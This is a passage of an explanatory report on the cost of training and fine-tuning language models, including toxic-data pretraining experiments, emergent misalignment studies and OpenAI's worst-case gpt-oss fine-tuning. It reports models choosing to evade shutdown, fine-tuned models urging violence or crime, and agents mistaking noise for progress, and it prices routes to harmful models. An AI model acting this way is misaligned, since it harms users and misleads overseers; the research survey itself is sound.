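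By March 2026 he had agents improving it. In about 700 trials over two days, they found some 20 useful changes that together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. The agents worked on a 12-layer model, and the changes carried over to the 24-layer one. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) gives two examples of what they fixed: a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism and a set of parameters that lacked regularisation, the usual protection against overfitting. Both were oversights in code that an expert had already tuned by hand. An agent called Station found a similar problem in the speedrun, where the compiled code had ignored one of the settings unnoticed for months.

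Prime Intellect's record-setting trial in May was less autonomous than its result suggests. Staff intervened about 100 times, though mostly to check on progress. Claude kept stopping to ask for instructions and sat idle for about 22 hours in its first session. In one phase the agents had to devise optimizers that nobody had published, and none beat the baseline. The agents' best results built on methods that human contestants had posted during the trial.

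In July METR compared the cost of using agents and people to speed up training. It gave each agent up to $10,000 of computing and model use, starting from the speedrun's March 2026 record. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. METR estimates that people could achieve the same gains for $2,500 to $4,000 of labour. Two older models recorded progress in their logs but achieved none, because they had mistaken random variation for improvement. The speedrun's maintainer said they would accept about 70% of the newer models' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

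Prime Intellect ran a harder test in August, with newer models. It made 153 runs with 18 models, giving each agent a rulebook and one short prompt but no internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 training steps; the human record was 2,600. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 81.7% of the gap. At September rental prices for an H200, the chips for that run cost about $7,600. No agent found a fundamentally new method, and some may have drawn on published ones in their training data. Nearly all the models produced similar ideas. The better ones repeated borderline experiments and revisited earlier failures, while weaker ones would treat a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad.

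An agent as good as those in the August trial could very likely get nanochat running for someone with no expertise and adjust it for a smaller graphics card. Those agents wrote experiments, launched them and fixed their own errors for days without help, and rerunning a published recipe is much easier than beating a record. But Prime Intellect had prepared the machine, the software and the text, which is where a beginner is most likely to get stuck. None of these trials had a beginner in charge. A beginner would also have trouble telling a careful agent from one that reports noise as success. The August trial included open-weights models, so this kind of help doesn't depend on one company's permission.

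### What a trainer with a toxic corpus keeps

Cheaper chips and 8-bit arithmetic lower training costs for any kind of text. The algorithms should mostly carry over too. Because the speedrun's rules fix the text, none of the 31-fold gain came from choosing a better collection. Karpathy took most of nanochat's improvements from the speedrun, and they generally kept working when he switched to FineWeb-Edu and then ClimbMix, though not all did. Both collections are much more like the speedrun's web pages than a message board is, so someone training on forum posts would probably need to retune some settings. Slang is a minor obstacle, since a trainer can build a new tokenizer from the forum's text, which took about a minute in one hobbyist's nanochat run.

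The savings from educational text don't carry over to toxic text. If Byrnes's estimate of an 8-fold saving is right, losing it would raise the January price from $73 to about $580. With Gundlach's estimate of 2 to 4-fold, the price would be between $150 and $290. Neither price would deter many people, but both hold only if extra computing can make up for worse text. On CORE it may not, since a model can't learn the chemistry for a science exam from posts that never mention it. Even a model trained on educational text can fall short of GPT-2. The hobbyist's model had 560 million parameters and trained on 11.2 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, more than Karpathy's January run used, but it scored 0.2219 on CORE, compared with GPT-2's 0.2565. A model trained only on forum posts would probably score lower and might not reach GPT-2's level at any price.

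That is a weak safeguard, because someone who wants a model to write forum posts needs only a low loss on forum posts, and the forum itself is the best training text for that.

If Li and colleagues didn't repeat any posts in their training sets, 4chan alone supplies nearly enough toxic text for one GPT-2-class run. Their largest training set had about 5.6 billion more tokens than their smallest, and the difference consisted of 4chan posts. Karpathy's January run used about 8.8 billion tokens, and the 1.80-hour run in March used about 6.3 billion. A second pass over the same posts would more than cover the shortfall, and OpenAI's own repeated passes show that a model can still learn from text it has already processed.

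Few forums are as big as 4chan. A forum with a million posts of 50 tokens each would yield 50 million tokens, under 1% of what the March run used. Matching that run would take more than a hundred passes over the text, and the model would largely memorise it. The speedrun's methods are designed for an unlimited supply of fresh text. NanoGPT Slowrun, a rival contest, instead limits entrants to 100 million tokens but lets them use as much computing as they like. This encourages large models with heavy regularisation and optimizers that need more computation. Someone training on a small forum is in much the same position, and would have to spend more on computing to get as much as possible out of the text.

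The trainer could also mix the posts into ordinary web text, as Li and colleagues did. Using ClimbMix for most of the mixture would keep much of the saving that comes from the data, and would work even if the forum were small. A mixed model would probably come closer to GPT-2's CORE score than one trained only on the forum, for little more than the headline price.

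## Experiments that pretrain models on toxic text

Researchers also mix forum posts into ordinary web text to study how toxic material affects a model. They compare several models that differ only in their training text. At the 2019 cost of training GPT-2, a dozen such runs would have cost about half a million dollars. Li and colleagues trained twelve models of about a billion parameters each, using computing that would cost less than $7,000 to rent today. They found that a model trained partly on 4chan posts was more abusive at first but easier to make civil afterwards.

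### What filtering costs

Until 2023 there was little public evidence on how filtering out abusive text affects a model's other abilities. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest GPT-2, on different versions of two public text collections. They scored documents with the Perspective API, a classifier that estimates how likely text is to be toxic on a scale from 0 to 1. They removed every document above a chosen score, trained a model on the rest, and repeated this with lower cutoffs.

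Models trained on more heavily filtered text wrote less toxic text. They were also worse at recognising toxic text, which matters to websites that use language models for moderation, and at answering ordinary questions. The strictest filter left 61% of the text and lowered average performance on questions by 2.7%. An inverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of documents, raised this average by 1.7% and produced the best model for recognising toxicity.

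Longpre and colleagues concede that filtered models may do worse because they have less text to learn from. The inverse filter is evidence against this, because it also removed text. But the team could afford to train each model only once, so a difference of 1.7% could be chance. Perspective also wrongly flags some neutral text. In one of the two collections, books had some of the best writing but also the highest toxicity, because novels contain swearing and sex, so a filter aimed at forum abuse will also remove some literature.

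### Adding 4chan to clean text

Li and colleagues avoided the problem of lost text by adding toxic material instead of removing it. They trained every model on the same amount of C4, a collection of web pages with most of the toxic ones filtered out. They then added posts from 4chan's politics board, which made up from 0% to 25% of the mixture in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting values.

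If models trained on different mixtures differ by more than the two runs of a single mixture do, the added 4chan posts are very probably the cause. It is less clear that the posts' toxicity is responsible, because they are also short, informal and argumentative, and the experiment has no comparison model trained on polite forum posts. The models trained on more 4chan posts also trained on more text in total.

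The largest of these runs took 192 chip-hours, which would cost $576 at $3 per chip-hour. All twelve runs would cost at most $6,912, about a sixth of Karpathy's estimate for the single run that produced GPT-2. A university department can pay for all twelve from an ordinary research grant.

The 4chan posts had little effect on the models' general ability. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks was 51% or 52% for every mixture. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where random guessing scores 25%, scores rose from 31.2% with no 4chan to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Differences this small could be noise. The models got steadily better at recognising toxic statements as the 4chan share rose, which agrees with the 2023 results.

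### Why toxic text might help

Li and colleagues explain their result by how models store concepts. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and a concept such as "this is an insult" tends to correspond to a direction in the space of possible lists. The model has to represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list, so the directions can't all be at right angles. If the direction for toxicity is close to the direction for another concept, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs that concept.

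They call this overlap entanglement. For concept i, with direction vᵢ of length 1, it is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j

A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as one of them.

To test whether scarce data increases entanglement, the researchers trained toy models whose lists contained only four numbers. The training data came from three random generators, each producing sequences of four symbols, so the models had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Even with the best possible packing, the average entanglement can't be lower than √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. In practice it was around 0.8. When the researchers made one generator's sequences rare, its features became more entangled than the rest. As they restored the missing data, the entanglement fell back towards the average. If real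 models behave the same way, a model that has rarely encountered insults will represent them in a way that overlaps with something unrelated.

The toy models contained nothing toxic, so Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in the billion-parameter ones. For each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, to predict whether people had labelled a statement toxic. In the model with 25% 4chan, the probes were more accurate by about one percentage point on average. More heads also had very accurate probes, which matters because the detoxification method acts only on those heads.

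A one-point gain is modest support for the theory. The team compared probes only at 0% and 25%, but the models were easiest to detoxify at 10%, so it is hard to tell whether clearer internal concepts explain that peak.

### Detoxifying the models

The main detoxification method was activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it generates text. Li and colleagues picked the 30 attention heads with the best probes and shifted those heads' output away from the toxic direction before each token, testing three strengths of shift. They also tried instructing the model to be respectful, fine-tuning it on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

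To measure toxicity, the researchers had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 demographic groups, some hateful and some harmless. RealToxicityPrompts contains half-finished sentences that tend to draw toxic endings. Perspective rated the continuations, here on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is more toxic. The loss on ordinary web text shows how much each method damaged the model's general command of language.

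| Detoxification | ToxiGen: clean / 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean / 10% 4chan | Loss: clean / 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 / 49.50 | 31.15 / 46.08 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 / 29.07 | 31.00 / 24.84 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 / 16.25 | 24.83 / 20.09 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 / 8.19 | 20.41 / 14.28 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 / 2.63 | 13.33 / 7.11 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
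| Fine-tuning | 39.27 / 37.62 | 28.00 / 25.78 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 / 27.45 | 29.67 / 13.02 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Without detoxification, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their pretraining data rose to 20%. With steering, toxicity fell until the share reached 10%, then rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered model trained only on clean data. Li and colleagues consider 10% the best share for models and datasets of this size and advise others to find their own by experiment.

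Strong steering achieves very low toxicity scores but makes the 4chan model much worse at predicting text. Its loss rises from 2.62 to 3.23, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls from 7.3% to 4.0%. Strong steering damages the clean model less, so comparing the two at the same strength favors the 4chan model. It is fairer to compare models with a similar loss. With medium steering, the 4chan model has a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 under strong steering. The 4chan model is then much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). The case for adding toxic text is strongest with weak steering, where the 4chan model does better on both tests and loses almost no fluency.

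The DPO result may matter more in practice, because developers widely use this kind of training and it adds no computation when the model runs. On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO lowered the 4chan model's toxicity score to 13.02 and the clean model's only to 29.67, with almost the same loss. The 4chan posts improved the results of ordinary fine-tuning very little.

The team also tested whether toxic pretraining makes a model harder to jailbreak, using an automated search for strings of text that get it to comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. The difference of 15 requests is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

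Li and colleagues tested one forum, one size of model and one automatic measure of toxicity, which is too little to support their claim of a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. The experiment also involved no readers, so it can't show whether anybody who came across the output would be worse off with a score of 49 than with 41.

### A contrary result from medical text

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters while hiding individual medical tokens from them, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then trained the models to refuse medical questions, and the filtered models learned this better than an unfiltered one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models needed bad examples to learn what to avoid.

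The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With the cruder method used in the 2023 experiments, which removes whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

Rathi and Radford present this as a difference between knowledge and toxicity, which is probably right. To refuse a medical question, a model only has to detect that the subject is medical. To avoid being abusive on any subject, it has to distinguish insults from neutral remarks in its own output, which may require training on examples of both. The 4chan result is therefore a poor argument for leaving material such as instructions for making weapons in the training data.

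### Text about misbehaving AI

Other researchers have varied a different kind of undesirable text, stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them might learn that this is how an AI behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

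The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or evading it, and counted how often it picked the bad one. They had based the synthetic documents on one set of scenarios, drawn from articles, and had not used the second set, drawn from textbooks, to write them.

| Training text | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
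|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. Better evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm comes from the filtered model, which made fewer bad choices on both sets. But these are base models choosing between two written options, so their choices show what a model predicts an AI would do. A 6.9-billion-parameter model couldn't carry out most of these actions anyway.

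All four models then went through the same further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model given bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be another case of the 4chan effect, in which early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to train away. But they trained each model only once, and the harm survived when they added the bad documents late in training instead of throughout.

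Early exposure could also make bad behaviour easier to bring back. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes models trained on artificial tasks, each with an aligned and a misaligned version. After aligned training, the experimenters fine-tuned the models on the misaligned version in a narrow area. For the harder tasks, the misbehaviour spread to other areas more readily if pretraining had included the misaligned version. The result comes only from artificial tasks because, according to the paper, full sweeps of pretraining data at realistic scale were far too expensive. The twelve 4chan runs show that such sweeps are now affordable for billion-parameter models.

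Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 H100-hours, or $60,000 at $3 an hour, a hundred times the price of a 4chan run. Tice and colleagues also got some of the benefit for much less by continuing to pretrain a finished base model on a billion tokens, half of them synthetic. If cost is proportional to tokens, this took about 36 H100-hours, or a little over $100. After the same further training, this model made 15.2% bad choices, compared with 13.2% for the model that had good examples throughout. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, the team said they still had to work out how much data is needed and when to add it.

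The only tests on much larger models suggest that such effects are fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used existing base models of up to 110 billion parameters. They continued pretraining one on 190 million tokens about a fictional shipping company whose charter puts fairness before profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 decisions with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, although the model still recited and endorsed the charter in conversation.

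These results are compatible, because the safety examples in Tice and colleagues' later training were mostly about toxicity and misuse and did little to contradict what the models had learned about AIs seeking power. Baines and colleagues' later training directly contradicted what their models had learned earlier. A tendency from pretraining seems to persist if later training doesn't address it, but to fade quickly under training that opposes it. If this holds for toxic text, careful pretraining would offer little protection against someone who deliberately fine-tunes the model on abuse.

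### An experiment built on nanochat

In August 2026 Julian Minder, of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, used Karpathy's nanochat code to train a pair of models with 973 million parameters on 7.35 billion tokens of ClimbMix. One is an untreated control, and the other, labelled "numtox", was trained on altered text. The model card *nanochat-d26 ClimbMix base model (973M)*, by jkminder, describes the project as a study on "inserting correlations into pretraining data" but does not explain the alteration. The name suggests a planted link between numbers and toxic text, but this is a guess. None of the scores on the control models' cards measures toxicity.

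The scores show that the treatment left general ability almost intact. The control's CORE score is 0.2485 and the treated model's is 0.2471, a difference far smaller than the spread between identical runs. Both scores are a little below that of the largest GPT-2. After reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, the control solved 16.83% of them and the treated model 13.65%, according to jkminder's card *pretraining-priors-d26-rl*. Each model had only one run, so this difference may not be real.

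Pretraining one of these models takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations by the 6 × N × D formula, about as many as a nanochat run that reaches GPT-2's level, so renting the hardware probably cost under $100. The reinforcement learning took 66 minutes on eight H200s, which would cost about $40 at September's rental prices. One researcher can now afford to run a controlled pretraining experiment, including the follow-up training.

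### What the teams did with their weights

Every such experiment produces several models, including some that behave too badly for the researchers to want to release them to the public. Li and colleagues don't link to their weights or discuss whether to release them. Their impact statement is a single sentence about the benefits of less toxic models. Longpre and colleagues don't mention a release in their main text either.

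Keeping the 4chan models private makes the findings harder to check, because anyone who wants to know why 10% worked best, or to run the missing probes, has to train the models again. Withholding them does little to stop a determined person from training one, since C4, the 4chan archive and the Olmo code are all public and a run costs $576.

However, publishing the weights would undo most of what the experiment achieved. Steering is applied while the model runs and isn't stored in the base model's weights, so anyone who downloaded the 10% model could leave it out and have the version that scores 49.50 on ToxiGen. DPO does change the weights, but further fine-tuning can reverse it. A model that is easier to detoxify is therefore useful to a company that runs it on its own servers, but much less useful as a safeguard in a public download. It is less clear how much harm the untreated version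 could do, since it scored only 8 points above the clean model on ToxiGen and 15 on RealToxicityPrompts, and the clean model was fairly toxic itself.

Tice and colleagues published everything, including the synthetic documents and the model trained on those about misbehaving AIs. They acknowledged that others could use the method to make a model worse, but judged the effect modest and noted that simpler ways exist. Their measurements support this marginal-risk argument. The documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points on one set of scenarios and not at all on the other.

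Minder released the control models under a licence that allows only non-commercial research. In the card for the chat version, jkminder's *pretraining-priors-d26-sft*, he warns that the model has had no safety training, will comply with harmful requests and should not be deployed. The base model was still private when he wrote the card, but it has since had its own public page. Honest users can learn the risks and terms from the warning and the licence, but neither prevents anyone from downloading the models. The control trained on mathematics problems was downloaded 71 times in a month.

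## Experiments that fine-tune existing models on harmful text

Making a pretrained language model toxic doesn't require billions of tokens of toxic text. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues noted that adapting a language model to a particular task often takes less data and computing than building a system from scratch. By then, researchers had already adapted GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda.

### Four extremist versions of GPT-2

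During GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI let four outside research groups study how people might misuse it. One was the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute, where Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie assembled four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Islamist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each.

The researchers tested whether each copy's output stayed true to its ideology. There was no accepted way to score ideology, so they listed the ten most distinctive terms in each copy's output. They also grouped the texts by topic with a program and checked whether the groups matched the four movements. They concluded that each copy soon picked up the finer points of its ideology and wrote about it consistently.

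The team's measures show that the models picked up each movement's vocabulary and subjects, but not whether their output would persuade anyone. The team had planned, but not yet run, a survey asking experts and lay readers to tell real extremist texts from fake ones. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on narrower text tended to make its output seem more human, and also made it harder for software to detect. Grover, a model that can detect machine-written news, missed most of the fine-tuned models' output. But it almost never flagged human writing as machine-written, so the team thought that flags on even 1% or 2% of an account's posts would be reasonable grounds for suspicion.

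A year later, two of the three, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), tested GPT-3 in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* and found it much better than GPT-2 at producing extremist text. Fine-tuning GPT-2 had taken hours without the best hardware, and each copy was largely limited to one ideology, so they could not easily get Islamist text from a model fine-tuned on white supremacist text. They explained that GPT-3 needed only a prompt because it had already learned a great deal about extremist communities from its training text (quoted in VentureBeat's *Cutting-edge language models can produce convincing misinformation if we don't stop them*). Using a stronger model mattered more than fine-tuning a weaker one. But GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could still cut off abusers.

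Fine-tuning a model to be toxic doesn't require collecting toxic text, because the model can generate it. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 130,000 documents of its own toxic output. Given ordinary story prompts, the fine-tuned model produced text with an average toxicity of 0.592 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.133 for the web pages OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. The team made this toxic copy in order to reduce toxicity in the original. When they steered the original GPT-2 away from words the copy tended to use, its toxicity on hostile prompts fell from 49 to 26 on a 100-point scale.

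### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad output can also make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to the training. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the work in January 2026.

Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the original training set as 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. After the fine-tuning, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

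The often-quoted 20% rate of misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how a model fine-tuned on insecure code usually behaves. As a control, Betley's team fine-tuned another copy on secure code, and it did not become misaligned. Since both copies were trained on code, the flaws in the insecure code must have caused the misalignment.

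Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

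A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted in much the same way, so the fine-tuning does more than remove refusals. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's internal activations and found a direction that they labelled a "toxic persona". Shifting the original GPT-4o's activations along this direction produced malicious answers, and shifting the misaligned models' activations the opposite way suppressed them. On this account, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, including vicious ones, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate the vicious ones. Further fine-tuning on only about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

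Wang and colleagues found a weaker effect when they fine-tuned on text written by people instead of by a model, and this is the result most relevant to forum posts. Broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. All the strong effects come from synthetic text, which is more uniform than the text on a message board.

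### How far the effect extends

Small models can also show emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment*, a one-week project at the end of a training course, Tennant, Timm and colleagues produced severe misalignment in small open models by fine-tuning them on dangerous medical advice. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that a team at Imperial College London found higher rates of misalignment after training on bad medical, financial and sports advice than after training on insecure code. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, cites results in models with as few as 500 million parameters, a third of the size of the largest GPT-2. Rates of 17% to 35% are typical of bad-advice experiments. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that range for four models and three subjects, and hardly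 any misaligned answers from copies trained on good advice.

The insecure-code result has been harder to repeat. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model on secure and insecure code with two random seeds. Only two models, each with over 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds, and three more did with one seed. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight other open models on insecure code, the average misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions was 0.00.

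Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible to harmful fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein found that they were, with a correlation of 0.67. Domingues and colleagues tested each of their eight models on 13 harmful datasets, 12 of them with a harmless version for comparison, and found no clear relationship. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible change). A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model scored 0.565 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 0.306. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001, possibly because the standard fine-tuning method they used leaves much of that model's unusual network unchanged. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on general ability tests, so some of its score may reflect lost ability rather than a learned tendency to cause harm.

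In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues found that the closer a question was to the training text in the original model's internal representation, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73). Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues found that their misaligned model seemed to recover after just 40 good examples. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the team made the lengths similar. This is a reason to be careful with the figure of 200 examples as well.

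Schreiber and Goldstein had some success teaching models the narrow behaviour without the broad one by stopping training early. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task and was still well behaved. However, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that behaviour inside and outside the training subject rose together along nearly the same curve in Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Training for less time mostly reduced the spread by weakening what the model had learned. Restricting the training to the model's later layers worked better for unsafe behaviour.

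Fine-tuning on harmless text can also have unexpected effects. Domingues and colleagues list experiments in which models became misaligned after training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, on scatological answers, or on facts that are innocent one by one but together suggest a particular person. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a case at OpenAI in which a quirk trained into one persona could surface throughout a deployed model. A company that screens its customers' fine-tuning data for toxic documents would miss all of these cases.

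Emergent misalignment is mostly a hazard for developers who fine-tune carelessly. Someone who wants a harmful model would get more dependable results by fine-tuning directly on the kind of text they want, as the Middlebury team did, because emergent misalignment is erratic and leaves most answers normal.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous the open-weights model, which has about 120 billion parameters, could become in expert hands. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They considered an attacker with expert skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

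People who have a model's weights can undo its refusal training. In this test, the modified gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. The team then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three leading open models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lost on the others. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It surpassed human experts on some written questions but not at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The extra training made hardly any difference in hacking, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

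OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reached the same conclusion about the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. OpenAI released the original gpt-oss and kept the fine-tuned versions private.

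The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to existing risk, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same harmful training. But they concede that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. They also warn that successive releases, each slightly ahead of the last, could push open models past the threshold, and that even small open models might reach it if progress continued at the same pace. The result therefore applies to one model in mid-2025 and is weak evidence about the open models of late 2026.

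None of this work would have made sense with a GPT-2-class model, which has too little factual knowledge to give competent advice on biology, however much it is fine-tuned on the subject.

### Price, data and capability compared

The 6 × N × D formula gives a rough cost for fine-tuning. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the one Willison ran on a laptop, a single pass over 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each (3 million tokens in total) would take about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the speed the H100s reached in the 4chan pretraining experiment, this is about 40 minutes on one chip, or $2. Failed attempts and the memory that a large model needs would raise the cost, but probably by tens of dollars rather than thousands.

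The price of fine-tuning rises with the amount of text. Fine-tuning the same 27-billion-parameter model on every post from a forum with 50 million tokens would cost about $34, nearly as much as training a GPT-2-class model from scratch. That much text is plenty for fine-tuning but far too little to train a GPT-2-class model well. Fine-tuning the 27-billion-parameter model on all 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan posts in the earlier experiment would cost about $3,800. Someone with that much text and only $40 would have to pretrain a small model, fine-tune a smaller open one or use a sample of the posts, which would usually be enough.

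| | Fine-tuning a strong open model | Training a GPT-2-class model from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About $2 in computing for 6,000 examples and 27 billion parameters; over $1 million for the attacker in the gpt-oss test | About $40 to match the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2; about 50 cents for the 124-million-parameter one |
| Data needed | Thousands of examples | 6 to 9 billion tokens to match the 1.5-billion-parameter version |
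| Resulting capability | Close to that of the original model, including conversation and expert knowledge | Fluent short passages, few reliable facts, no ability to follow requests without more training |
| Dependence on released weights | Complete, but one download is enough | None, though most people use public code and text |

### When training from scratch is the better choice

Nobody seems to have directly compared fine-tuning an existing model with training one from scratch, so the case for fine-tuning rests on separate experiments. That case is very strong for tasks that need knowledge or conversation, such as helping with hacking or replying to a scam victim. For propaganda, the best evidence is the improvement from a fine-tuned GPT-2 to a GPT-3 that was only prompted.

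A more capable model may add little when the texts are short. In a Cornell survey that Solaiman and colleagues describe, about 75% of readers found fake news stories from the two largest GPT-2 models credible, roughly the same as for real *New York Times* articles. The researchers had picked the most readable three or four stories out of every 20, so the result overstates the quality of the models' typical output. But a propagandist could do the same, and in a follow-up without such picking, readers often explained away factual errors they had noticed. Solaiman and colleagues also cite a study in which a fine-tuned version of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 wrote convincing fake reviews for Yelp and Amazon. A weak model was good enough for that task, and downloading one was still easier than training one from scratch.

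Someone who trains a model from scratch needs no provider's permission, accepts no model licence and leaves no record of downloading weights. That independence can be worth $40 to a business that dislikes the terms attached to an open model. It is worth much less to someone planning abuse, who can ignore the licence and keep using a downloaded model after its developer withdraws it. It would matter to that person only if usable open models became hard to find, and too many copies exist for that to happen soon.

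Control over the data is a better reason for pretraining from scratch. Fine-tuning leaves most of what the original model learned in place, which is presumably why a few hundred harmless examples could undo emergent misalignment. Only pretraining from scratch can produce a model that has never been trained on a given subject. Researchers need this for experiments like the 4chan one, as do people who build models of a single historical period. A propagandist might want a model trained without any of the arguments against an ideology. Such a model would have little other knowledge, and it could be harder to correct afterwards, though nobody has tested this.

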